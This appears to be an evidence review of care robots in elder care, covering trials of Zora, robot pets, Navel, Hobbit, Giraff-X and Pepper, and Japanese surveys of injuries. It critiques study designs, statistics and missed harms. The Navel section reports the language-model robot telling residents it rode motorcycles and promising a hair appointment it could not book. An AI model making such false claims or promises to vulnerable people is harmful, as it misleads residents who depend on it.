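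These scores could have shown whether residents' mood improved and for how long. But the students did not follow the protocol consistently, and Huisman and Kort concluded that the scores from spring and autumn 2016 could not be compared. They published scores for only six residents, all from a single session, and one of the six was no more involved during the session than before it. One student joined in to encourage the residents, and another noticed that residents kept looking at them. Nobody observed a similar activity without the robot, so even reliable scores could not have separated Zora's effect from that of an hour's company and music.

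Most of the organisations used Zora once or twice a week in 2017. After a year it had reached about 59 of their 160 wards and locations, or 37%. Staff used it mainly for exercise, along with singing, quizzes and bingo.

Eleven of 13 organisations also used Zora with one resident at a time. In these sessions a care worker typed the robot's words, and had to type quickly and accurately to keep the conversation going. Staff valued the sessions highly, and one resident who had not spoken for a while began talking to Zora. Because a care worker was writing Zora's replies, this doesn't show how residents would respond to a robot that can hold a conversation by itself.

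Staff became less positive over time, as their average scores on the questionnaire show.

| Topic (seven-point scale) | 2016 (19 staff) | 2017 (18 staff) |
|---|---|---|
| Usefulness | 2.94 | 2.46 |
| Ease of use | 3.58 | 3.02 |
| Ease of learning | 4.99 | 4.81 |
| Satisfaction | 3.89 | 3.04 |
| Effect on residents | 4.54 | 3.71 |

By 2017, only ease of learning scored above 4, the midpoint of the scale. With so few respondents, none of the five decreases is statistically significant in a standard test that treats the two years' respondents as separate groups. Huisman and Kort think staff were frustrated because improvements to the robot took longer than expected.

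Staff were more positive when asked about their work. Two-thirds said they had more fun, and 79% said they were happy when they worked with Zora. Staff can enjoy a robot without finding it useful, and usefulness had the lowest score in both years.

Slow start-up was among the main complaints in both 2016 and 2017. Weak Wi-Fi, short battery life and software failures were less of a problem by 2017, but speech had not improved enough. Residents could not always understand Zora, and it often misheard them. Zora also fell over unexpectedly while moving. The study lists this as a stability problem but does not record how often it happened or whether anyone was standing nearby. Some of those falls could have come close to injuring someone if they happened while a group of frail people was exercising.

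Almost all the Dutch organisations continued in 2017 without further subsidy, whereas Sakura kept none of its three robots. The Dutch organisations had a telephone helpdesk, regular meetings with other users, and students who could help staff operate the robot. The students also collected data for the evaluation, so it is unclear how well the homes would have managed without them. Huisman and Kort report that a Finnish study of Zora similarly found that residents liked the robot but varied in how they reacted to it, and that staff needed time to experiment.

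### The British trial of robot pets

Robot pets need less preparation than Zora because nobody has to program an activity or type a conversation. Paro costs about £5,000, which limits how many homes can buy one. The Joy for All cat and dog are much cheaper robot pets that move and make animal sounds.

*Implementing Affordable Socially Assistive Pet Robots in Care Homes* (Bradwell, Edwards and colleagues, 2022) reports a test of robot pets in eight care homes in Cornwall. The homes had 253 residents, of whom 83 took part in the individual measurements. Thirty gave their own consent, and relatives or other authorised people decided for the other 53. The researchers matched the homes in pairs by the number of participants, their age and the severity of their dementia, then randomly chose one home from each pair to receive the pets first.

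In January 2020 the four chosen homes each received a robot cat and a robot dog to keep. Staff decided when to use them and with whom. The other four homes continued their usual care. The researchers had planned a stepped-wedge trial, in which homes start using a device at different times and researchers measure throughout, but the pandemic made this impossible. They instead compared the two groups over four months, with baseline measurements in December 2019 and a follow-up in May 2020. All eight homes had pets for the next four months, but the researchers collected only interviews and a brief staff assessment of each resident.

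The main outcome measure was the Neuropsychiatric Inventory, on which staff rate symptoms such as anxiety, apathy and delusions. Higher scores are worse on all four scales in the table. The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the pets had no effect.

| Measure | Homes with pets, before → after | Homes without pets, before → after | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuropsychiatric symptoms (0–120) | 19.2 → 9.6 | 16.6 → 19.4 | below 0.001 |
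| Disruption to staff's work (0–50) | 4.4 → 3.2 | 5.5 → 5.5 | 0.03 |
| Challenging behaviour (0–400) | 43.4 → 31.9 | 54.9 → 48.2 | 0.35 |
| Communication problems (0–48) | 16.6 → 17.2 | 20.6 → 22.0 | 0.18 |

Neuropsychiatric symptom scores halved in the homes with robot pets, and the two groups' changes differed by 12.3 points, which is a large difference. Depression, anxiety, apathy and delusions improved significantly more with the pets, but agitation did not. Bradwell and colleagues also report an improvement in elation, but their figures for this symptom conflict. The comparison group's baseline is identical to its baseline for anxiety and does not fit the change they report.

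The p-values make the results look more certain than they are. The researchers randomised eight homes but analysed 63 residents as if each had been assigned separately. Residents of the same home share its staff, routines and outbreaks of illness. The homes were randomised within four pairs, so there were only 16 possible assignments (2^4). Even if the actual assignment produced the largest difference of all 16, the probability of a difference that large in either direction would be 2 in 16, or 0.125. A test based only on how the homes were assigned could therefore never produce a p-value below 0.125, let alone below 0.001.

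Staff also knew whether their home had robot pets, so hope or gratitude could have influenced their ratings. Two workers in each home were supposed to complete the follow-up scales together, but the pandemic prevented this. The trial lost two measures that relied less on staff opinion, because too few residents answered the questions about loneliness and the researchers could not collect medication records.

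### Deaths and daily use during the pandemic

Twenty participants died before the follow-up, 15 of the 41 in homes with robot pets and five of the 42 in the other homes. Bradwell and colleagues asked the homes about the deaths, and the answers suggested the pets were not involved. Eleven of the 15 deaths were in two nursing homes whose participants had severe dementia on average, so frailty or local outbreaks could explain the difference.

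Infection from shared pets is still a plausible risk. The researchers gave the homes a cleaning protocol, but the homes mostly didn't stop passing pets around in groups until the fourth month, well into the pandemic. With only eight homes and so many deaths from other causes, the trial could not have detected a small increase in infections caused by the pets. It compared symptoms only among residents who survived.

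Staff recorded 516 hours of use in diaries over the first four months. The average interaction lasted 3.9 hours, and some residents kept a pet all day and night. Staff most often gave entertainment, anxiety, agitation or boredom as the reason for using a pet. The diaries have entries for only 109 of about 480 possible days in the homes with pets, and staff may have been more likely to make an entry when a pet had worked well.

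Bradwell and colleagues conclude that the pets' appeal did not wear off over eight months. The evidence for the second four months comes from interviews, because staff had stopped keeping diaries. Residents had also lost visitors and outings during the lockdown, which may have kept them interested in the pets for longer than usual.

Five of the 18 pets broke or became damaged, including one that someone dropped in urine. Only two needed replacing.

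### One worker's memory of each home

At the end of the eight months, one staff member in each home judged how the pets had affected each resident. By their judgement, among the 61 surviving participants with an answer, the pets had benefited 40, had no effect on five and had a negative effect on one man. The other 15 had not interacted with them. Bradwell and colleagues also report positive effects for 85% of the residents who interacted with the pets, but the share among all 61 was 66%.

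These judgements are weak evidence. Each worker had to remember up to eight months of a pandemic and summarise the experience of as many as 12 surviving participants, including what happened on other people's shifts. The answers for the second half of the period could not be checked against diaries, because none were kept. The worker also had to guess how each resident would have felt without the pet.

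A single rating can also hide harm, because the worker had to choose one even if a robot cat calmed a resident in February but led to fights over it in June. The diaries and interviews contain 11 mentions of residents disliking the pets and 12 of jealousy or possessiveness, yet only one resident received a negative rating. Some of these mentions may concern the same person, or residents outside the group of 61, but they suggest that the ratings missed some bad experiences.

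The 61 answers also came from just eight people, so they are not independent observations. Seven of the 15 residents who had not interacted with the pets lived in one home, where most participants had little or no dementia. A different mix of homes, or a more sceptical worker in two or three of them, could have changed the result considerably.

### Evidence on Paro

Earlier trials of Paro also had mixed results. Bradwell and colleagues cite a 2015 Norwegian cluster randomised trial in which Jøranson and colleagues found less agitation and depression among people with dementia who took part in group sessions with the robot. Staff in that trial may have been more alert to improvements because they were taking part in research, the same problem as in Cornwall. In a later cluster randomised trial, Moyle and colleagues found no significant effect on agitation.

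Results also depend on what the robot is compared with. In a trial with 160 hospital patients, half kept a Joy for All pet throughout their stay and the others received 15-minute visits from a nursing student. Those with a pet had less delirium and loneliness and fewer falls, which few such trials count. However, the trial compared a pet that was always present with a short visit, and its results may not apply to care homes where dozens of residents share two pets.

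### Emma, Oskar and Willi

Newer companion robots compose their own sentences. Navel, a 72-centimetre robot from a Munich start-up, has large animated eyes, recognises faces and remembers parts of earlier conversations. Evangelische Heimstiftung, a large non-profit care provider in south-west Germany, has used two Navel robots since late 2023. Staff named the one in Albershausen Emma and the one in Mannheim Oskar.

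The provider paid for the pilot entirely from its own funds, according to *Social Robotics in Long-Term Care* (2026), a case study from the International Federation of Robotics, an industry association. Worldcrunch reports that the robot costs 28,000 euros to buy or 970 euros a month to lease, so leasing becomes more expensive than buying after 29 months. Another care home, run by EVIM, bought its robot with about 35,000 euros in donations. The manufacturer complains that German care insurance law does not let homes bill for such systems, but it was due to deliver its 100th robot in March 2026, as heise online's *Soon 100 social robots from Navel Robotics in use* reports.

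A language model produces Navel's speech. The care provider Evangelische Heimstiftung said in *KI im Pflegeheim* (2024) that the robot used ChatGPT. Worldcrunch later reported that it ran on GPT-4o mini, a smaller OpenAI model, through Microsoft's cloud. Navel told people that it loved riding motorcycles and promised to make a hair appointment that it could not book. It could not listen while speaking, and when it tried, it answered itself. Navel's developer has updated it several times, so it may now make fewer mistakes.

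Trained members of the activity staff start each session with Emma or Oskar, stay with the resident throughout and help when communication fails. Sessions usually last 10 to 30 minutes and take place at least two or three times a week, either one-to-one or in groups of up to five.

Care workers using the robot Navel could see which residents it held data on but not what those residents had said, according to Worldcrunch. Some workers wanted access to the conversations because residents confided more in the robot than in them. If a resident tells the robot about pain or despair while no worker is present, privacy rules may prevent staff from finding out. The founder of Navel Robotics leaves it to care providers and lawmakers to decide whether staff should have access.

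The provider's own research institute evaluated the robot in cooperation with the manufacturer, and an outside ethics committee reviewed the evaluation. Staff completed questionnaires before and after the trial, and researchers observed sessions, recorded videos and interviewed residents, staff and managers. Evangelische Heimstiftung's *Viel Freude bei Bewohnern, hohe Erwartungen bei Mitarbeitenden* (2025) reports that residents enjoyed the robot and became more mentally active. Staff tended to need more time, mainly because the robot could not move around by itself. IFR likewise reports no measurable reduction in workload.

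The project also aimed to find out whether Navel reduced apathy, loneliness and difficult behaviour, according to Evangelische Heimstiftung. Neither the provider's summary nor IFR's reports a measured change in any of these, and neither describes a comparison group. Yet Navel Robotics claims in a flyer that research institutions have measured a positive effect on the cognitive abilities of people with dementia. The flyer lists the provider's institute and the Technical University of Munich. Interviews and observations can show that a resident joined in a conversation, but not that the robot improved the resident's memory or reasoning.

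Individual accounts are more positive than the workload results. Waltraud, a resident in Albershausen, was sceptical at first but came to feel connected to Emma and likes the robot's jokes. She told World Press Photo for *Emma the Social Robot* (2026) that she still prefers human contact.

Willi is another talking robot in German elder care. DW's *AI in nursing homes* (2026) describes it as recognising faces, remembering conversations and offering companionship, but calls the technology "far from perfect". Emma's pilot is much better documented, though its results apply to Willi only as far as the robots are alike and staff supervise them in similar ways.

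The Johanniter, a German charity, are testing Navel at three facilities in Saxony in a study that will run until the end of 2028 and examine residents' reactions and staff workload, according to Radio Dresden's *Sachsens Johanniter testen Roboter in der Seniorenbetreuung*. The manufacturer wants Navel to move through a home independently and fetch residents for lunch. That could remove the main cause of extra work, but the worker who now steps in when a conversation goes wrong would no longer be there, so the results from Emma and Oskar would provide little evidence about safety.

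### Do robot pets deceive people with dementia?

Manufacturers make robot pets look and sound alive, and some residents believe they are. In the Cornish interviews, staff mentioned this 14 times and also described residents feeding the pets.

The objection is that a resident's comfort may depend on a false belief that her illness prevents her from correcting. If she would have hated being fooled when she was well, giving her the cat takes advantage of her dementia. This could be disrespectful even if she never finds out and feels better for having the cat, so a trial that shows less anxiety cannot determine whether the objection is right. A few comments in the Cornish interviews also raised the concern that the pets were infantilising.

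One reply is that people can enjoy a robot without being deceived. Residents in the German pilot generally saw Navel as an object, and one who said he had "grown attached" to it need not have thought it was alive. This is convincing for people who understand what the robot is. But the Cornwall residents who used the robot pets were less likely to understand, because they had much more severe dementia than those who did not use them, with an average score of 33 on a 54-point scale compared with 15.

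Defenders can also argue that correcting a false belief is not always kind. A woman with dementia who learns that her cat is a machine may be upset, forget the explanation and be upset again the next day. Leaving the false belief alone may be justified if the cat calms her enough to avoid a sedative, but is much harder to defend if the cat replaces visits from staff or family. The Cornish trial could not collect medication records and did not measure how much time residents spent with other people, so it cannot show whether the robot pets reduced sedative use or human contact.

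Staff can reduce the deception by saying what the robot pet is when they introduce it, never claiming it is alive, and taking it away if the resident seems unhappy. They may still have to decide whether to correct a resident who insists it is real. That decision depends partly on whether her present contentment matters more than the values she held before her illness. Homes could ask relatives, who may know what she would have wanted, or ask residents themselves while they can still answer.

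Talking robots can also make specific false statements. Evangelische Heimstiftung made avoiding deception a principle of its pilot and explained the robot to residents and families beforehand, but a language model can still invent things. A resident who believes that Navel rides motorcycles will probably come to no harm, but one who believes it has booked a hair appointment may wait for a hairdresser who never comes. The defence based on comfort does not apply, since the resident gains nothing from the false promise. False statements are more serious if robots also remind residents to take their medicines, as some in German care now do, according to Euronews' *Emma und Willi* (2026).

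## European Union trials of robots that move and act on their own

Several years before Navel entered German care homes, European Union projects tested robots that moved around older people's homes with no care worker present. Hobbit, a wheeled robot with one arm, spent about three weeks in each of 18 homes in 2015. The MoveCare project's robot, Giraff-X, stayed in older people's homes in Italy and Spain for months in 2019 and 2020. CARESSES, a joint project with Japan, tested a Pepper robot that held conversations on its own in care homes in 2019. Both home robots failed often, and CARESSES found a significant benefit on only one of 12 measures. None of the three projects included people with advanced dementia.

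### What "autonomous" meant

Hobbit's software switched between prepared routines, such as driving to a room or picking up an object, and followed fixed rules about which routine could come after another. Bajones (2023), in *Enabling Long-term Human-Robot Interaction*, explains that users started most routines by touchscreen, voice, gesture or call button. The robot started some itself, including recharging and responding to a suspected fall.

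Giraff-X took more of the initiative. Software in the cloud chose when the robot should deliver a reminder or ask a question, and the robot then searched the home for its user without needing their agreement. *User feedback and remote supervision for assisted living with mobile robots* (Luperto, Romeo and colleagues, 2022) describes how the robot asked whether the person wanted to do the activity then, and how the software rescheduled it if the answer was no.

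Pepper chose greetings and topics using stored knowledge about English, Indian or Japanese culture, and adjusted them to the resident's answers. In *The CARESSES Randomised Controlled Trial*, Papadopoulos, Castro and colleagues (2021) report that, for safety, Pepper stayed in one spot in the resident's room and only turned to face them. The trial therefore tested autonomous conversation without autonomous movement.

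| | Hobbit | MoveCare | CARESSES |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in the main analysis | 16 of 18 | 10 of 14 | 33 of the 35 who started |
| Time with the robot | About 3 weeks | 10 to 23 weeks | Up to 18 hours over 2 weeks, for 23 residents |
| Moved between rooms | Yes | Yes | No |
| Who could step in | A contact person by phone, and visiting technicians | Technicians with a live view of the system | Researchers nearby, watching by video |

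Other robots in European trials had a human driver. GiraffPlus put an earlier version of Giraff-X into 15 homes for up to a year, but a caregiver steered it remotely. The trial's length therefore doesn't show that a robot could find its own way around a home.

A robot that was autonomous in one study could be remotely controlled in another. In a later laboratory experiment with Hobbit, Bajones had an operator in the next room steer it with a game controller and stage failures, while participants believed it was working by itself. The person who had given the last command usually helped the robot. The experiment tested people's willingness to help but did not measure how often the robot would need it.

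### Who took part

Hobbit's participants were aged 75 to 90, lived alone and had at least moderate difficulty with movement, sight or hearing. Sixteen of the 18 were women. The researchers chose people who had fallen in the previous two years or were worried about falling. They excluded people who were bedridden, needed round-the-clock care, had a pacemaker or could not use the robot because of dementia.

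Researchers also excluded people whose homes had stairs, high doorsteps, fixed carpets or free-roaming pets. In the homes they accepted, they sometimes removed loose carpets, cables and furniture, and laid ramps over thresholds. These changes would have made a count of falls hard to interpret, because people trip over carpets and cables too.

MoveCare accepted only people over 65 who lived alone, had no cognitive impairment, and had no pets, rugs or stairs at home. Its robots could not enter bathrooms, for privacy and safety reasons.

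In CARESSES, staff at eight English care homes and one Japanese home nominated 134 residents they thought suitable. Researchers screened them for memory problems, aggression and frailty, and considered 99 eligible. Of these, 45 agreed to take part, ten dropped out before testing began and two withdrew after one or two sessions with the robot. The 33 who finished were about a quarter of those nominated, and only three were Japanese. *The CARESSES study protocol* had set a target of 45. Being too tired was the most common reason for refusing, given by 14 people, so the trial probably missed many residents with the least energy.

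People with dementia may have problems that healthier volunteers do not. *Social robot for older adults with cognitive decline* reports that users with dementia in MARIO, another European project, had difficulty with a robot that combined spoken and visual cues. Engineers usually add a second kind of cue to make a robot easier to use, and a trial that excludes people with dementia would not reveal that this can make it harder to use.

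### How often Hobbit worked

The Hobbit robots were in use for 268 days in total, after 31 days of introduction, and switched off for another 75. Bajones classified each function on each day as working, partly working or not working, based on checks by the research team, users' phone calls and the robots' logs. The table shows these counts beside the users' ratings. Not everyone rated every function, and a few chose a middle rating.

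| Function | Days fully working | Days partly working | Days not working | Users who said it worked well | Users who said it worked badly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop on command | 208 | 39 | 21 | 6 | 1 |
| Drive to a chosen place | 183 | 61 | 24 | 15 | 1 |
| Emergency response | 155 | 82 | 31 | 4 | 1 |
| Follow the user | 40 | 31 | 197 | 0 | 7 |
| Calendar reminders | 18 | 147 | 103 | 6 | 3 |
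| Pick up an object | 14 | 87 | 167 | 1 | 9 |

Bajones gives higher percentages because he counts a partly working day as half a working day. By that method, the emergency function worked about 73% of the time, although it worked fully on only 58% of days. Counting this way makes sense for a music player, but an emergency function that only partly works may fail when someone needs it.

The command to stop the robot did not work at all on 21 days. Hobbit also had a hardware switch, but the user had to walk up to the robot to press it. *User Experience Results of Setting Free a Service Robot for Older Adults* (Vincze, Bajones and colleagues, 2016) recommends adding a cancel button that works from a distance. It also reports better results than the table shows, with a success rate of over 98% for navigation and no trouble picking up objects on 18% of days. The navigation figure may count single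 journeys instead of whole days.

Users called the robot to them 2,458 times and cancelled about half of these calls. They asked it to pick something up 592 times, and 543 of these requests were cancelled. A command was logged as cancelled if the user gave another before the robot had finished, so not every cancellation was a failure. One Austrian participant made 272 of the 592 requests, while one Swedish participant called the robot only six times in three weeks.

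Despite this record, users valued picking up objects more than any other function, according to Vincze and colleagues. The users were judging what such a robot could do for them if it worked.

Hobbit's emergency function was meant to make people safer at home. The robots raised 555 alarms, about two for every day in use, and users raised another 94, but no real emergency happened in any home. The trial therefore could not show whether Hobbit would have detected one. Some of the false alarms came from the fall detector, and others came from the exercise programme, because the software misclassified arm movements as the crossed-hands signal for help. Anyone answering two false alarms a day would soon be tempted to ignore them.

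### Whether Giraff-X did better

Giraff-X had four more years of development and a long series of tests. In the laboratory, it succeeded well over 90% of the time at navigation, docking and speech recognition. It then had trouble with narrow doorways and with returning to its charger during a nine-day rehearsal in a Milan flat. The team tried to fix these problems before the main trial.

In the ten homes that Luperto and colleagues analysed, the robots covered almost 14 kilometres and lost track of their position 455 times, or about once every 30 metres. The robots found the user in 76% of searches. When a robot was in front of someone, the conversation worked in 98% of cases. In the Hobbit trial, by contrast, speech recognition had failed most of the time for most users.

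The system requested 1,539 reminders, questions and weight measurements, and the robots completed 1,130, or 73%. Luperto and colleagues report a success rate of 86%, which excludes 232 requests that the robots did not carry out. They see these as a good result because the robot detected that circumstances were unsuitable. That is fair when the user was out, but less convincing for the roughly 7% of requests that failed because the system had lost its internet connection or the user had switched it off.

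The analysis also leaves out two Spanish participants with poor internet connections, one of whom had a robot that could hardly move during the trial. Three other robots had hardware failures and took about two weeks each to replace, and the researchers did not count that time. The results therefore apply to robots with a good connection and working hardware, and an ordinary buyer would probably have had more trouble.

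The robots did not collide with any user during 488 hours of movement. This is encouraging, but 488 hours is too little to rule out a rate of roughly one collision per home per year. A robot that hit someone once every 163 hours on average would still have about a 5% chance of completing 488 hours without a collision (e^−3 ≈ 0.05). At the robots' average of 3.7 hours of movement a week, 163 hours is about 44 weeks of use, though some robots moved much more than others.

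### What logs show that questionnaires do not

At midnight in a man's flat in Italy, a microphone wrongly detected a call for help. The software normally kept the robot, Giraff-X, still at night but made an exception for emergencies. The robot searched for the man for half an hour but could not find him because he was asleep behind a closed bedroom door. It then got stuck behind a half-closed door and asked aloud for help, which woke him. He cancelled the task and went back to bed. Two hours later, with its battery nearly empty, the robot woke him again, and he got up to push it to its charger.

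The team reconstructed these events from the log, explained them to the man and changed the system, and he decided to stay in the trial. A questionnaire at the end might have recorded him as a satisfied user. But the log shows that a false alarm twice got him out of bed at night, which is a fall risk even if the robot never touches him, and that the robot could not have reached him if he had really needed help in his bedroom.

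Hobbit's logs show similar problems. When users reached for the touchscreen, the software often interpreted the movement as the "come closer" gesture. Bajones recommends that the robot wait up to 0.2 seconds before acting on a gesture made close to it, in case a touch follows. The logs also showed that the software could get stuck in a loop when a message between two of its parts went missing.

Vincze and colleagues say the Hobbit robot should always keep at least 30% of its battery charge so that it can find the user and complete an emergency call. The log recorded the battery level on only one occasion when the robot went to recharge by itself, and it was 9%. A user was unlikely to notice this because the screen did not always show the battery level.

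Users' ratings have a further weakness. Bajones cites research showing that older people tend to praise prototypes and blame themselves when something goes wrong. In the Hobbit trial, some users were unsure whether they were at fault when a command failed.

Logs can also be misread. Gestures were the most frequently logged way of controlling Hobbit, but many of them were hands reaching for the touchscreen. Some users complained that reminders never arrived, and one likely explanation is that they had pressed "Break", which also cancelled reminders. Researchers had to compare the logs with what users said to find this out. They often could not tell from MoveCare's logs why a conversation had failed, because a noisy room and a user walking away looked the same in the logs.

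### How Hobbit's users changed their minds

Living with Hobbit made several participants more wary of robots. The researchers gave them a questionnaire on negative attitudes towards robots before the trial, halfway through, at the end and a week later. The median score for emotions in dealing with robots rose from 9 to 11 out of 15, where a higher score is more negative. On this part, ten of the 16 people analysed became more negative and two became more positive. Bajones concludes that the trial caused insecurity and anxiety. Scores on the other two parts did not change significantly, and Vincze and colleagues describe the general attitude as positive and unchanged.

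All the participants said Hobbit had not made them feel safer at home, although all but one considered the robot itself safe. A week after the trial, seven were more worried about falling than before, six were equally worried and three were less worried, a difference that could be due to chance. Before the trial, participants expected the robot to be like a friend or a pet, but by the halfway point they no longer saw it that way. Most thought of it more as a toy than as something that would help them stay at home for longer.

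Halfway through the trials, the researchers made Hobbit more sociable without telling the users. It began using people's names, starting conversations and offering to return favours. Users liked hearing their names but found the offers annoying, so the team reduced them before the trials ended. The change had no measurable effect on users' attitudes. Every user had the less sociable version first, so any effect would have been hard to separate from growing familiarity or frustration.

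### Wellbeing in CARESSES

Unlike the home trials, CARESSES had a comparison group. Researchers randomly assigned residents to a culturally adapted Pepper, a Pepper with more limited software, or usual care without a robot. Those with a robot had six sessions of up to three hours each, the first for training. They did not know which version they had, but all residents knew whether they had a robot.

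| Average score, before → after | Adapted robot (12 people) | Limited robot (11) | No robot (10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional wellbeing (0–100, higher is better) | 83.0 → 89.3 | 74.2 → 74.9 | 82.8 → 67.6 |
| Coping with daily activities despite emotional problems (0–100, higher is better) | 86.1 → 90.3 | 87.9 → 60.6 | 73.3 → 53.3 |
| Loneliness (8–32, higher is worse) | 14.9 → 14.3 | 18.8 → 17.2 | 15.7 → 16.5 |

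Of the 12 comparisons between the adapted robot and usual care, only emotional wellbeing showed a significant difference (p = 0.019). With 12 tests, a strict correction for chance findings would require a p-value below about 0.004. Most of the difference came from the group without a robot, whose average fell by 15 points while the adapted-robot group's rose by six. Papadopoulos and colleagues suggest that some residents may have been disappointed to see others get a robot. The scores of the group without a robot also became much more spread out, so steep falls among a few of its ten members could account for much of the result.

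Residents with the limited robot got significantly worse at coping with daily activities. The robot may have harmed them, but residents without a robot also declined by 20 points, so it may not have been the cause. The difference between the two robots on this measure was not significant (p = 0.066), so the value of cultural adaptation remains unproven.

The researchers' presence also makes the results harder to interpret. They trained the residents, watched every session by video and stepped in when the technology failed. Residents with a robot therefore got extra human attention, and some may have held back because they knew someone was watching. Papadopoulos and colleagues do not report how often the researchers intervened or whether there were any adverse events. The team left out medication reminders because of ethical concerns, so the trial did not test one of the riskier tasks a care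 robot might perform.

Loneliness did not change significantly, but the University of Bedfordshire's press release, *Culturally competent robots could improve mental health and loneliness in older people*, quotes the lead researcher as saying "we have demonstrated that robots can help alleviate" poor mental health and loneliness.

### After the projects ended

When the researchers took Hobbit away, participants missed it for about a day, and most were happy to put their carpets and furniture back. Its parts cost 16,000 euros, which Vincze and colleagues considered too expensive for its intended users. One MoveCare participant in Italy kept her robot for two extra months during the COVID-19 lockdown and called it a great support, but she relied on the project's technicians to maintain it remotely. Eight years after the Hobbit trials, Bajones wrote that mobile service robots were still not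 widely used in private homes.

Summaries of European projects can make them sound more successful than they were. For example, *Robotics in Elderly Healthcare* (2023), an academic overview of 20 projects, describes Hobbit's goal as giving users a "feeling of safety and being supported". Hobbit's trial had measured this feeling and found no improvement.

Hobbit's speech recognition and cameras date from the mid-2010s, and CARESSES tested Pepper's conversation before robots used large language models, so their failure rates are a poor guide to how a robot built in 2026 would perform. Closed doors, lost internet connections and people standing in the robot's way are likely to remain problems for longer, because they depend on the home as much as on the robot.

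Newer studies have not always tested robots more rigorously. The researchers who operated Stretch by game controller showed it to older people in a simulated home to help them imagine living with it, but did not leave it with them. *A field study to explore user experiences with socially assistive robots* describes how researchers in the Guardian project installed a small robot called Misty in older people's homes and phoned after two days to ask about faults, a check that could reveal only the faults users had noticed.

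*Navigating human-robot interaction challenges in private and residential aged care homes* (2026) argues that evaluations should also measure the burden a robot creates, how it recovers from failures, how easy it is to maintain and its long-term reliability. The Hobbit and MoveCare trials had already collected some of this information. For a robot meant to work without a research team, the most useful addition would be a count of every time a person had to rescue it.

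## What the evaluations measured and which harms they missed

Evaluations of care robots have mostly measured how staff spend their time, how many people a home employs, or how residents and workers feel. Few counted injuries. The table compares the main studies from Japan and Europe, including an earlier night-monitoring trial that the health ministry ran in 15 homes in fiscal 2019. It also includes *A rise-assisting robot extends life space and improves facial expressions* (Kato, Yoshimi and colleagues, 2022), which studied three residents who used Resyone, the bed that turns partly into a wheelchair.

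| Study and device | Size | Duration | Comparison group | Main outcome measure | Who supplied the data | Adverse events counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health ministry, private homes, 2025: sensors, radios, software | 12 homes | Three rounds of five days | None | Working time | Care workers | Only whether the change had caused any |
| Health ministry, nights, 2025: sensors, radios | 10 facilities | Rounds before and after | None | Working time at night | Night staff | Only whether any occurred |
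| Health ministry, nights, fiscal 2019: sensors, cameras | 15 homes | 5 to 10 nights | Other floors or homes, in 13 of the 15 | Working time at night | Night staff | No |
| Eggleston and colleagues: any robot | 857 homes | One survey | Homes in prefectures planning fewer subsidies | Number of staff | Homes | No |
| Subsidy lottery: any robot | 200 facilities | 2020 to 2023 | 128 that lost | Number of care workers | National database | No |
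| Lee and colleagues: any robot | Two surveys of nursing homes | 2020 and 2022 | Homes with fewer robots | Staffing and quality of care | Homes | Falls and pressure ulcers |
| Wright: Hug, Paro, Pepper | One home, 80 residents | Seven months | None | None fixed in advance | The researcher | Described, not counted |
| Kato and colleagues: Resyone | 3 residents | Six weeks | None | Places visited, facial expressions | Care workers | No |
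| Matsumoto: Lovot | 49 workers | Ten weeks | The same units without the robot | Staff wellbeing | Workers | Those caused by the robot |
| Huisman and Kort: Zora | 15 locations | Two years | None | Staff opinions, residents' mood | Researchers, students | No |
| Bradwell and colleagues: robot pets | 8 homes, 83 residents | Eight months | Four homes, for four months | Psychiatric symptoms | Care staff | Deaths |
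| Evangelische Heimstiftung: Navel | 2 homes | Since late 2023 | None described | Residents' reactions, workload | The provider's institute | No count reported |
| Bajones: Hobbit | 18 homes | Three weeks | None | Reliability, users' attitudes | Researchers, robot logs | Faults and false alarms |
| Luperto and colleagues: Giraff-X | 14 homes | 10 to 23 weeks | None | Tasks completed | Robot logs | Collisions |
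| Papadopoulos and colleagues: Pepper | 33 residents | Two weeks | Ten residents without a robot | Wellbeing | Researchers | Not reported |

Seven of the 15 studies had some kind of comparison. Of these, the subsidy lottery, the robot pet study and the Pepper trial assigned the robots or subsidies at random, but none of the three measured injuries as an outcome. Wright's fieldwork and the Hobbit trial recorded far more about what went wrong, but neither had a comparison group.

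In eight studies, the main data came from the homes' workers or managers. They know the residents best, but an honest accident count may require them to report their own mistakes.

Care homes that evaluate their own equipment also tend to check for the benefit they bought it for. In the health ministry's fiscal 2018 survey, 76% of homes with monitoring devices had bought them partly to prevent accidents and near misses, compared with 10% of homes with wearable transfer aids. Of 180 homes that had evaluated monitoring devices, 86 used accident or near-miss data. Lifting someone with a transfer aid can injure them, but of 69 homes that had evaluated wearable aids, four looked at accidents and 62 looked at the strain on staff. Of 35 that had evaluated free-standing aids, four looked at accidents and 26 looked at the strain on staff.

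### How often homes report harm

The best Japanese evidence on harm comes from two surveys rather than the trials. In fiscal 2018, 26.3% of 1,262 homes with care robots reported ever having had an accident or near miss involving one. A year later, the health ministry surveyed 1,669 homes, most of them known buyers of care robots, and 94 (5.6%) reported an injury or similar event caused by a robot in the previous year. Seventeen homes (1.0%) reported an event that led to a doctor's visit, but 35% left that question blank.

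The two surveys had different questions, so their results do not show that robots became safer. The first survey's questions covered near misses as well as accidents, with no time limit. The second's covered injuries within one year, although many of the events homes described were near misses.

In the second survey, 8.8% of homes where a committee oversaw the use of robots reported a harmful event, compared with 4.5% of homes without a committee. Committees are unlikely to cause accidents. These homes may have had more devices, or they may have been better at noticing when a device was involved in an accident. If they were better at noticing, the true figure for the other homes is higher than 4.5%.

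### Injuries during transfers and skin damage

Homes described several injuries from lifting and moving people. In one case, a worker had not hooked a sling onto the lift's hanger, and the resident fell with the sling. In another, an arm got trapped as staff reattached part of a device to its main body. A fastening belt pinched someone's skin. Residents got bruises on the chest and under the arms from a transfer aid that they lean forward onto, and a net that staff left permanently under a resident led to a pressure ulcer.

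The observers who timed 45 transfers with Hug could also have recorded slips and trapped limbs, but only a later skin check could have found bruises that appeared the next day. Lee and colleagues found a favourable average result for pressure ulcers, but an average could not reveal an injury from one badly used net. They also found a link between mobility robots and falls, which is the only statistical sign of physical harm in any of the studies.

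### Late, missed and unanswered alarms

Of the 94 homes that reported an event in the fiscal 2019 survey, 58 said it involved a monitoring device, 11 named another kind of robot, and 25 did not specify. Some sensors failed to detect residents who weighed too little. Others sent the alert when the resident was already standing or on the floor. Some lost their Wi-Fi connection, and a resident had unplugged one.

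Many failures involved staffing or how people used the device, rather than detection. In 15 accounts from homes, nobody had switched the device on. One worker was not carrying the receiver when a resident at high risk fell, and a lone night worker was busy with someone else. In the earlier survey, 19% of homes with an accident or near miss blamed excessive trust in the device.

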